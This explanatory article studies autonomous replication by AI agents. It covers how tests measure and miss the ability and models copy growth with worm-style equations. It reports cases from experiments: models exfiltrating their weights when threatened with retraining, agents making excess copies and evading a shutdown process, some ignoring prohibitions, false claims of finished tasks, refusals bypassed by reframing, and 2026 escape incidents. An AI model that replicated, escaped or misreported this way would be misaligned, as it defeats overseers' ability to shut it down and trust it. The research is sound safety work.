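# Undetected Autonomous Replication in AI: Contained Nuisance or Compounding Harm

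## What autonomous replication is and what it means to miss it

An AI model replicates autonomously when it sets up working copies of itself on other computers and keeps them running without human help. AI companies and government testers look for this ability in new models because it would make a misbehaving system harder to turn off. Someone would have to find and disable every copy. Tests can miss the ability, and researchers disagree about what would happen if they did. Some expect a costly nuisance, like existing computer viruses, that defenders could contain. Others expect the copies to gather money, hardware and skill and use them to make more copies, so the damage would grow faster the longer it went on.

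### What a copy consists of

The models discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. It requires loading the weights into the memory of suitable chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and using a program called an inference server to feed text in and return the output.

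A model returns only text, so to copy anything it needs a harness (older papers write "scaffolding"), the software that turns its text into actions. The harness sends the model a prompt that describes a goal and lists the available actions. The model writes its next action, such as a command to list the files on a disk. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends. The model, harness and prompt together make up an agent. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built their test agents around this loop in the 2023 paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*.

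A working copy therefore needs all of these parts, plus hardware strong enough to run them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines a full replica similarly, as the weights, application code and runtime environment, all placed on another machine without human supervision.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested agents that copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), from one machine to another. The weights came to about 119 gigabytes, and running them took two H100s, data-centre GPUs that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The researchers counted an attempt as a success once the new copy answered requests. A copy can pass that test and then sit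 idle, so they checked separately whether a copy could make another. In one run across four rented machines, each copy also passed on the original prompt, without which the next machine would have held a working model with no task.

### The term ARA and the steps of replication

The usual abbreviation, ARA, comes from the 2023 report by Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote it in a team that later became METR, an independent tester of AI models. It stands for autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has ARA to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

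- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and try another.

This list deliberately omits stealing the weights from the developer. The team wanted a threshold that would help bound the risk even after a leak or theft, when the model might have easy access to its weights and criminals might be training it further.

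Later work tends to include that step. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four areas, which Air and colleagues list as obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying onto new hardware and persisting. The resources are chiefly computing power and the means to pay for it. Deployment means getting the copy to run. Persistence means keeping it running when the machine restarts, the bill falls due or an administrator notices something odd, and this is where the "adaptation" in ARA matters most.

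An agent that does three of the steps perfectly and fails at the fourth leaves no lasting population behind it. Because every step is necessary, an easy way around a hard one can make replication much easier. For an open-weight model, for example, obtaining the weights is hardly an obstacle. In a minority of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agents worked out, unprompted, that their weights were available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there instead of moving the 119 gigabytes from the host machine.

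### What gets copied, and who is in charge

Some agents spread a model other than their own. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their Claude and GPT models on servers that the models cannot simply copy from, so when Air and colleagues tested these models, the agents installed Qwen's weights instead. The Qwen model they left running was less capable at this task than the best of the agents that had installed it. A closed model that prioritized reach over exact copying could spread this way without stealing its own weights.

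A lighter kind of replicator doesn't copy model weights. An agent's instructions, personality and memory of past work can fit into a few text files. For agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that drew wide interest in early 2026, those files take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of the Qwen weights. The agent copies the files to a cheap server, starts the public harness there, and sends its requests over the internet to a model hosted by a company. The copy needs no GPU, but it does need an account, and the company can close the account or block the requests. Defenders have no such control over a copy with its own weights. This control is limited, because the agent can move to another provider or to an open-weight model on hardware that nobody supervises. In the second case, it is much the same as a replicator that copies its own weights.

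Replicating agents also differ in whether a person controls them. A person may launch one for fraud or espionage, much as criminals already release worms, programs that spread from computer to computer without a person's help. That person supplies the starting hardware, the money and the purpose, and police can look for him. An agent that starts on its own initiative must itself get its weights out of the developer's systems or rebuild something like them, and as Air and colleagues point out, the most capable models may need specialised and much larger hardware. Copies that a person launched can also end up under no one's control if the operator loses interest or loses the password.

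### Ability and inclination

Most measurements test whether a model can replicate, not whether it tends to try. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately excluded inclination from their test. When a model refused a task, the overseer replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue from there.

The evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is patchier. Air and colleagues collect several results from controlled tests. In work by Zhang and colleagues, over half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests; it then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control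 condition. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, even as measured ability rose steeply. So far, the behaviour has mostly needed a trigger that researchers supplied. That may change, because developers now train models to pursue goals over long stretches of work, and an agent with a long task does better if nobody shuts it down halfway. The tests above do not settle whether this training will lead models to replicate without such a trigger.

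News coverage of the 2026 incidents made the distinction harder to see because it used the word "escaping" loosely. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that the word can cover. Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's computers. Breaking out is getting past the limits that a developer has put around a model, such as a closed test environment. Both have happened. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that further unwanted hacks came to light in the following weeks.

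In October, Sourbut described full escape and insider infiltration, in which a model works against an organisation from within, as still hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby". Autonomous replication by a developer's own model belongs with full escape because the model can keep running elsewhere after the developer ends the original run. A model that breaks out of a test and into another company's systems, but still runs only on its developer's chips, stops when the developer ends the run.

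A breakout also doesn't prove that the model wanted to leave. A security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* attributed the July events to careless engineers and a system that followed its instructions, adding that "capability is not the same thing as intent". This is a fair caution about motive, but it is less reassuring about consequences, since a copy that spreads because of a badly worded instruction uses the same machines as one that spreads on purpose.

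### What a false negative is

A false negative here is a test result or judgement that a model cannot replicate when it can. A model can gain this ability without being trained for it. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a system that gets better at writing code might also write code to replicate itself.

The ability to replicate can also appear after testing, because it depends on the whole agent and not only on the model's weights. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on the risk from a model, because further training, better harnesses or purpose-built tools could produce a more dangerous agent from the same model. A finding that a model cannot replicate may therefore be correct for the agent tested but wrong for one that someone else builds six months later.

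The mistake does damage only through the decisions people base on it. A developer who believes a model cannot replicate may guard the weights less strictly, give the model freer access to the internet, or publish the weights. Even then, the model does not spread unless it acts on the ability or a person puts it to use. Once the weights are published, the model's reluctance gives little protection against a person who wants it to replicate. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of the 124 first-stage runs by Air and colleagues, but the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get around them by presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety evaluation. Further training can remove such refusals altogether.

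The consequences also depend on whether anyone can correct the error later. A company that hosts its model and discovers the error in time can restrict what the model may do, but no one can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a middle case in which the weights have reached only a limited group and authorities might still step in, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that no further copies exist.

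Failing to notice that a model can replicate is also different from failing to notice its copies. A developer could overlook the ability but hear about the first copy within hours because it ran up a bill on a customer's account. Another developer could know that its model can replicate and still lose track of a stolen copy.

### Bounded harm and compounding harm

Harm is bounded if it stops, or if the total grows no faster than in proportion to time. Suppose 1,000 copies run scams, each costs its victims $100 a day, and the number of copies cannot rise. The losses come to $36.5 million a year. That is serious crime, but the annual losses are no higher in the tenth year than in the first.

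One reason to expect something like this is that each copy needs expensive hardware for every hour it runs, and must rent or steal it. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding ones that are both reachable and easy to break into is probably the main bottleneck. Defenders also keep shutting copies down. Society has some practice at this. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from existing cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a year and still calls the problem largely manageable. The models that testing misses should also tend to be the ones that can barely replicate, because testing would probably have caught a model that replicated easily, unless it was hiding the ability.

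Harm compounds when the existing copies bring in more copies, more resources or more ability. Kinniment and colleagues made this case early on, asking what a system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. It could spend its earnings on more copies and faster computation, fine-tune itself, write itself better harnesses and possibly train more advanced successors. It could also work on skills that matter for a catastrophe, such as designing bioweapons. Even crude methods like ransomware and blackmail could do great harm at that scale. On this view, only the first generation would be barely able to replicate. Selection would add to the harm even without a plan, because the variants that survive removal are the ones that make further copies. A developer who had ruled out autonomous replication would have prepared nothing to stop it.

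*The Closing Window* says that some systems with ARA might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm, but that a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. A population of weak copies could therefore grow quickly for a while and remain a nuisance. To become more than a nuisance, the copies would have to get better at something besides copying, or become so numerous that their petty crimes added up to a disaster. Both would take time and machines, and so depend on how quickly one copy can produce another before somebody removes it.

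## When a population of copies grows, levels off or dies out

Two rates largely determine how many copies an undetected replicator will leave running. Each copy sets up new working copies at a birth rate *b*, and copies stop running at a removal rate *m*, both measured per copy per day. Copies can be removed without anyone recognising them, such as when a rental contract lapses or an owner wipes a server that has become slow. One replication test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes an automated process that periodically scales down running services to free up resources.

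### The growth equation

Call the number of running copies *N*. As long as suitable machines are plentiful, *N* changes at a rate equal to births minus removals:

*dN/dt = (b − m)N*

The population grows exponentially if *b* exceeds *m* and shrinks towards zero if *m* exceeds *b*. A copy runs for 1/*m* days on average and produces *b* new copies a day, so the reproduction number is *b/m*.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use this equation for agents that break into computers to run more agents. They calculate the birth rate from the chance that an attempt succeeds, the number of copies a success adds and the time an attempt takes. Doubling the chance of success therefore raises the birth rate as much as halving the time per attempt. They don't count a new copy until it can help add others.

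The equation implies that, without removals, the population doubles every 0.693/*b* days (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Half of any batch of copies is gone after 0.693/*m* days, which is a copy's half-life. The population shrinks exactly when this half-life is shorter than the doubling time without removals. If copies would otherwise double every three days, defenders must keep removing half of any batch in less than three days to shrink the population.

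This assumes that all copies are about equally likely to be removed. If a tenth of them run on machines that nobody checks, and copy themselves to similar machines, that tenth keeps doubling whatever happens to the rest.

Exponential growth ends when machines run out. If *K* is the ceiling, the usual correction multiplies births by the share of the ceiling that is still free:

*dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − mN*

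The population follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and looks exponential at first, then flattens. Without removals, it flattens at *K*. If copies are removed at a rate *m* that is less than *b*, it flattens lower, at *K*(1 − *m/b*), where births and removals balance.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose one copy starts on day 0, the unhindered doubling time is three days (Anthropic's estimate for spread by hacking is also in days), and 100,000 machines could each run one copy. Then *b* is 0.693/3, or about 0.23 per day. If nobody removes any copies, the population doubles ten times in the first 30 days to reach about 1,000, and passes half the 100,000 ceiling at about day 50.

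| Removal rate | Half-life of a copy | Reproduction number | Average copies on day 30 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | About 1,000 | 100,000 copies, half of them by day 50 |
| Half of *b* (0.12 per day) | 6 days | 2 | About 32 | 50,000 copies, half of them by day 94 |
| Twice *b* (0.46 per day) | 1.5 days | 0.5 | About 0.001 | Dies out |

Removal at half the birth rate buys six weeks and halves the final population, but it doesn't stop the growth.

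The halfway date is roughly the logarithm of the ceiling divided by the growth rate. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* applies the same rule to the 2001 worm Code Red and gets about seven hours. Logarithms grow slowly, so a mistake about the ceiling hardly changes the date. If the copies double every three days, a ceiling of a million machines instead of 100,000 delays the halfway date by only ten days. A mistake about the doubling time matters far more, since a doubling time of six days instead of three moves the halfway date from day 50 to day 100.

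The population stays small for most of this time. On day 30 the copies occupy about 1% of the machines they could eventually fill.

### From copies to harm

A simple measure of harm is the copy-day, one copy running for one day. Suppose nobody notices the population until day 30, and defenders then remove copies at twice the birth rate. The population takes another 30 days to fall back to about one copy, and the episode adds up to about 8,800 copy-days, half of them after the discovery. If the discovery comes a week later, on day 37, the total is about 42,500 copy-days, nearly five times as many.

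Even that favors the defenders, because it assumes they can remove a fixed share of the copies however many there are. Suppose instead that they can shut down at most 500 copies a day. On day 30 the population produces about 230 new copies a day, so the defenders can shrink it. On day 37 it produces more than 1,000 a day, so it keeps growing despite their efforts, although neither the model nor the defenders have changed.

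Over a longer period, the effect of a week's delay in detection depends on whether the population is growing, levelling off or dying out. It may already be dying out, because ordinary removal exceeds the birth rate even with nobody looking for the copies. If the removal rate is twice the birth rate, a single starting copy leads on average to only 4.3 copy-days in total, about 80% of them in the first week, so a second undetected week adds less than one copy-day. However, *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that unauthorised copies can accumulate even though each line of descent dies out, if an expanding authorised population keeps producing new ones.

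If the population has a fixed ceiling, each week of delay adds more harm than the last while the population is growing, then a constant amount once it reaches the ceiling. With 100,000 copies running, each further week adds 700,000 copy-days. That weekly harm is bounded, but at the earlier figure of $100 per copy per day it comes to $70 million.

Harm compounds when the copies raise *K* by gaining machines or raise *b* by getting better at replication. If they also learn to do more damage per copy, harm grows faster than the number of copy-days. Suppose the copies have filled the 100,000 machines and then raise the ceiling by 5% a week. Each week of delay adds 5% more copy-days than the one before, and after a year a single week adds about 8.8 million copy-days instead of 700,000. During the first month, this population can look just like one with a fixed ceiling, because both double every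 three days. An investigator who counted the copies on day 30 could not tell which population would grow past 100,000.

Crawley and Tanaka work out one way that compounding could begin. If copies cooperate and pool what they find, each attempt is more likely to succeed in a larger group, so the birth rate rises with the group's size. The group shrinks if it is below a critical size, because removals outpace births, and grows if it is above that size, even though no single copy has become more capable.

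In one example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but would need to succeed in 20% to keep their population steady. Each doubling of the group multiplies its failure rate by only about 0.976, but the success rate still reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might release a model whose copies could multiply from a start of 500.

The exact figure of 463 deserves little weight. Halving the assumed gain from cooperation moves the threshold to about 13,000 agents, and doubling it moves the threshold to about 86. Nobody has measured this gain for the task of adding agents. Crawley and Tanaka take the shape of their curve from results on other tasks, and they note that OpenAI's published multi-agent data on cybersecurity-related tasks stops at 16 agents. They also hold the supply of machines and the risk of removal constant. Both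 assumptions favour growth, because in practice machines would become scarce and a large group would probably be easier to spot. Even so, a reproduction number measured on a few copies may not hold for many.

### Chance in the early days

The growth equation describes averages, which can be misleading when there are only a few copies. A lone copy may lose its machine before it replicates, even if copies like it usually survive and replicate.

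The branching process, a standard model of family lines, gives the exact odds. Let *q* be the chance that a line starting from one copy eventually dies out. The next thing that happens to the copy is either its removal, with probability *m*/(*b* + *m*), or the birth of a new copy, with probability *b*/(*b* + *m*). After a birth there are two independent lines, and both must die out, which has probability *q*². So

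*q = m/(b + m) + q² × b/(b + m)*

When *b* exceeds *m*, the chance *q* that one copy's line dies out is *m/b*, or one divided by the reproduction number. Otherwise *q* is 1 and extinction is certain. A population that starts with *k* copies dies out only if every line does, so when *b* exceeds *m* its chance of extinction is (*m/b*) to the power *k*. *Predicting the Impact of Measures Against P2P Networks on the Transient Behaviors* (2010) applies this result to computers that pass a file on to one another.

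With a reproduction number of 2, a single escaped copy fails to start a lasting population half the time, while ten copies all fail about once in a thousand cases. With a reproduction number of 1.1, a single copy fails 91% of the time and ten copies all fail 39% of the time. A leaked copy that disappears is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot sustain itself. Even with a reproduction number of 2, three separate leaks of one copy each would all die out one time in eight.

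The average number of copies includes lines that have died out, so the average for surviving lines is higher. In the middle row of the table, nearly half of all lines have died out by day 30. The average that day is 32 copies across all lines and about 63 across the surviving ones.

Luck also affects the timing of outbreaks that take hold. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours, it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile was 80% because some runs hit several good targets early. They advise against designing defences for the average case because those defences would regularly fail.

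Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, apply the branching model to worms that try random internet addresses. Extinction is certain only if each infected machine infects, on average, no more than one other over its whole period of activity, regardless of how fast it does so. Limiting each infected machine to about 11,900 addresses would have ensured that Code Red died out. They calculate that a limit of 10,000 would have given a 99% chance of the worm infecting fewer than 360 machines. By the same reasoning, a slow AI replicator whose copies survive for months can have a higher reproduction number than a fast one whose copies last a day.

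### The growth curves of recorded worms

The Code Red worm broke into web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software. Its first version, in July 2001, had a bug that made all copies try the same sequences of addresses. Extra copies therefore found hardly any new machines to infect, so the number of infected machines grew linearly and stayed small.

A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected computers in about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the logistic equation to the traffic reaching one site. The equation matched well with a rate of 1.8 new infections per infected machine per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes. The real curve diverged from the model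 near the top. Moore and Shannon attribute this to people repairing or isolating machines during the day, and to the worm's built-in instruction to stop spreading at midnight.

Some infected machines had wrong clocks and kept the worm alive, so it started spreading again on 1 August and came back every month after that. The birth rate in August was only about 0.7 per hour. The code was the same, and Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the meantime. The birth rate thus depends on the surroundings as much as on the program.

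Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster. CAIDA (2003), an internet measurement group, estimated that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The same paper puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, rather longer than the fit above implies. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had clogged the networks, although there were still plenty of vulnerable machines left to infect.

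Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast for a human response, but this was some 400 doubling times after the start and did nothing to limit the number of infections. In the *Internet Quarantine* simulations by Moore and colleagues, containing a worm like Code Red required an automatic response that began within minutes and covered nearly all internet paths. Those minutes are a fraction of Code Red's doubling time. For a population of AI copies that doubles every three days, the same fraction would be many hours, long enough for people to act if they have detected the copies.

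Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is the best-documented case of what happens after a population of copies peaks. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By early 2009 defenders had largely cut its operators off from the infected machines, and the operators later abandoned it. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* put the number of systems still infected around April 2010 at well over 6 million.

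*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the Conficker worm in 62 countries until September 2014. In country after country, infections grew logistically, reached a plateau, typically around the end of 2010, and then slowly declined. The median country lost 37% of its infections per year, a half-life of about 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

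The logistic equation is a fair guide to the early weeks of an outbreak but a poor one to later years, because with constant rates it predicts a permanent plateau. Asghari and colleagues had to add a separate formula for the decline in the years after the peak, and they doubted that rates stay constant for that long. A likely reason for the decline is that the ceiling fell as people patched or replaced old computers.

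### How AI copies would differ from worms

The most obvious difference is size. Slammer was 376 bytes and fit in a single network packet, and Code Red was about 4 kilobytes. The Qwen weights are 119 gigabytes, about 30 million times the size of Code Red. A machine infected with Slammer could in principle try more than 30,000 addresses a second over a 100-megabit connection. Sending the Qwen weights once over the same connection takes more than two and a half hours. Copies of the model therefore couldn't spread anywhere near as fast as Slammer, but the transfer time is short compared with a doubling time of three days.

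Hardware is probably the tighter limit. Code Red could run on any server with the flaw, alongside the server's normal work. A large model needs GPUs, which lowers the ceiling on the number of copies. Each copy also uses nearly all the capacity of its GPUs, so their owner is likely to notice it sooner than a worm, which raises the removal rate. A ceiling of 100,000 copies would have been modest for a worm but would be very hard for a model to reach. At the prices that Air and colleagues give, renting hardware for that many copies of their larger Qwen model would cost $12 million to $19 million a day.

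By contrast, the ability to adapt could keep an agent's birth rate up where a worm's would drop, because the agent could look for a new flaw when the old one closes, or debug its own tools. Code Red depended on one flaw, and its birth rate fell as owners closed it. Its first version was faulty and nearly harmless, and someone had to release a corrected one. Nimda, another worm of 2001, had at least five ways of spreading and kept going for months, but its author had to build in all of them beforehand. Unlike worms, however, models sometimes refuse, as Qwen did, and refusals lower the birth rate for as long as they last.

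Nobody has a growth curve for AI copies like those for computer worms. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security expert O'Reilly said that "malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades" but knew of no case in the wild involving locally run language models. Without an outbreak to measure, any estimate of the birth rate has to start from tests of whether a model can carry out the individual steps of replication.

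## How tests measure replication and how they can miss it

Testers either split replication into separate tasks or have an agent copy itself between machines in a closed laboratory. Both methods give a success rate under particular conditions, and testers must judge how much those conditions helped or hindered the model.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* splits replication into parts using an adapted form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to everything that must happen for it to occur. It divides replication in the wild into weights, resources, deployment and persistence, then keeps dividing until each branch ends in something that can be tested. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families.

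In one family of tasks, the agent must open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must move a model's weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. In the recursive replication family, the agent must install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy must then do the same. All the tasks run in a sealed environment, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible.

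The designers conclude that a model that cannot do all of these tasks probably cannot replicate. They don't conclude that a model that can do them all is able to replicate, because it might still fail to put them together. The first conclusion also depends on the tree including every route, since a model that fails all the identity checks could still run on stolen machines.

*RepliBench* (2025) tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 when tested on only the hardest variants. The models could rent cloud machines, write programs that spread themselves and extract model weights protected only by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

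Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

*pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰*

A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt, so a model can reach it while failing 14 attempts out of 15. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure for an agent that can keep trying, because one success after a day of failures still produces a copy. It overstates the ability of an agent whose failures have consequences, such as when a cloud provider blocks the account after the second forged document.

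Those scores are now out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The institute averages over ten attempts per task, so 60% is the success rate per attempt. A model would need to succeed on only about 9% of attempts to score 60% on pass@10. The leading models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

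Public scores have not kept up with the models. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, an unofficial tracker, still ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and had not been updated for 13 months. In hacking experiments by Air and colleagues, the share of runs in which the model installed a working copy of Qwen rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

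Later in 2026, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents are evidence about how models behave, but little evidence about whether a model could keep a population of copies running.

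### From separate steps to a whole replication

Suppose replication takes ten steps and an agent succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its scores on the individual steps would therefore make it seem much closer to mastering replication than it is.

Real steps are seldom independent, so the true figure could be well above or below 11%. If the agent notices when a step has failed and gets one more try, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole chain 66%. If some runs go well throughout because the agent understood the machine correctly at the start, the chain could succeed as often as 80% of the time. It could also fail every time, such as when the ten steps together produce more text than the model can take in at once. With their open-weight models, Air and colleagues divided the work between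 two agents to avoid this problem. An average of component scores is therefore a poor guide to the birth rate, and only a test of the whole chain can narrow the range.

### The Fudan experiments

Tests of the whole chain led to an open disagreement in March 2025. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested at Fudan University in Shanghai could replicate. Some of the successful models had as few as 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and could run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested much stronger models on replication tasks and concluded that those models posed minimal risk.

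The Fudan researchers ran ten trials of each system. The agent ran in a container, a lightweight virtual machine, and was told to replicate itself in a new one. The prompt gave the address, ID and password for a login service. The agent had to log in, start the new container, copy its weights and harness across, install the necessary software and launch both the inference server and the agent program. To make this harder, the researchers left some packages off the list of required software. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running within the time limit and answered a greeting. The limit was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others.

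Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded in seven of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in three. In December 2024, the same team had reported that two other open-weight models succeeded in five and nine of ten trials.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests failed to draw out what the models could do. At every turn, the Fudan harness made the model state what it understood, what was missing and what it had learned, then plan three steps ahead. The companies had published too little about their own harnesses for anyone to check this explanation.

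The tasks also differed, which is the main objection to the Fudan result. The agent did little more than copy and start files on a machine that, as Air and colleagues also point out, it could access from the start. The researchers supplied the password, the project folder contained ready-made scripts for launching the model, and the new container came with a suitable GPU. Nobody tried to stop the agent, and it didn't have to pay for anything. OpenAI's tests, by contrast, included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the original definition of ARA requires a model to make money and spend it on computing power.

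This objection defeats the broad claim that these systems could replicate in the wild, but not the narrower finding that small open-weight models could already install a working copy of themselves on a prepared machine. Anyone who took the companies' "minimal risk" to mean that current models couldn't do even this would have been wrong. Someone would have to run the Fudan harness on the companies' tasks to find out how much of the gap in results came from a better harness and how much from an easier task.

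### Agents that copied themselves unasked

The Fudan prompt told the agent to replicate, but *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 21 models without that instruction. Each model ran an online service on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that starts, stops and moves programs across many computers. Each model had ten trials per task.

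In one task, the agent had to keep its queue and response times within healthy limits as requests piled up. Adding copies of itself was the natural solution. According to the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers the same experiment, the agent had a manual of cluster operations and, where necessary, administrator rights. It could create the copies with a single command.

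The researchers treated only excess copies as a sign of danger. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials. Qwen made 66 copies in total and exceeded what it needed in every trial, while Claude made 20 and never did. A test that recorded only whether they could replicate would have given them identical scores.

In the other task, an automated process kept shutting down the agent's copies to free up resources. Adding more copies to the same group did not help, because the process would shut those down too, so the agent had to set up a separate group that the process could not reach. The two models' results were the reverse of those in the first task. Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in none. A tester who had run only the first task would have reported Claude as restrained.

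The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports results on this task for all 21 models, which date from May 2025 or earlier. Eleven made too many copies in at least some trials. Only seven set up the separate group in any trial, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in seven trials out of ten. Some of the excess copying resulted from confusion. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already set up a stable new group, but it misread the continuing loss of its old copies as a sign that the plan had failed and built another group.

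Zhang and colleagues also argue that the threat of shutdown can make a model disregard a prohibition, but their evidence is thin. OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in nine of ten trials under the standard instructions and in two when the instructions forbade it to use cluster resources. It replicated in three when the researchers added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown, but one extra trial could easily be chance. The prohibition itself had a much clearer effect, which varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating altogether, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten trials and Qwen3-32B in nine.

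These agents replicated without being asked because making copies was an ordinary way to do the job. Copying themselves within the cluster is quite different from leaving it to run elsewhere, which none of the tasks called for. But the results show that a model's restraint in one setting does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

### How a capable model can fail a test

Weak prompting or poor tools are probably the most common cause of a false negative. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further, gives them less computing power per task than it could, and does not always build a special harness. The harness can also make a run fail when the model was on course to succeed. In the main Qwen experiment by Air and colleagues, the agent gained full control of the target machine in 64% of the runs it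 did not refuse. It then launched a helper agent to do the copying, and the helper found the model files in only 26% of runs. A better handover might have let many of the other runs succeed.

Testers can underestimate a model's ability to replicate when they count refusals as inability. In the same study, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36. Its success rate is 15% if refusals count as failures and 33% if testers exclude them. The lower rate better predicts what happens when someone simply asks the model to replicate, but the higher rate matters more if a thief has the weights and can train the model not to refuse.

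Some refusals are hard to recognise. During RepliBench runs, the AI Security Institute saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, or stop early despite instructions to continue. A grader who looks only at the final score would count all of these as a lack of skill.

A test with too few runs can miss an ability that shows up only occasionally. If a model's true success rate is *p*, it fails *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Researchers usually treat a rate as ruled out once this probability falls below 5%. If all *n* runs fail, the highest rate not ruled out is roughly 3/*n*.

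| Runs without a success | Highest true rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 47 | 6% |
| 85 | 3.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

GPT-5 had no successes in 47 runs and GPT-5.1 had none in 85, again excluding refusals. The Fudan study ran ten trials per system, which is too few to rule out replication by the 21 systems that never succeeded. A system with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten trials about 60% of the time.

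A population of copies could grow even if only 6% of replication attempts succeed. Suppose a copy makes one attempt a day and runs for 30 days before somebody removes it. It would produce 1.8 new copies on average, so its reproduction number would be well above 1. To be 95% confident that the reproduction number was below 1, a tester would need to see 89 failures in a row under conditions no harder than the real ones.

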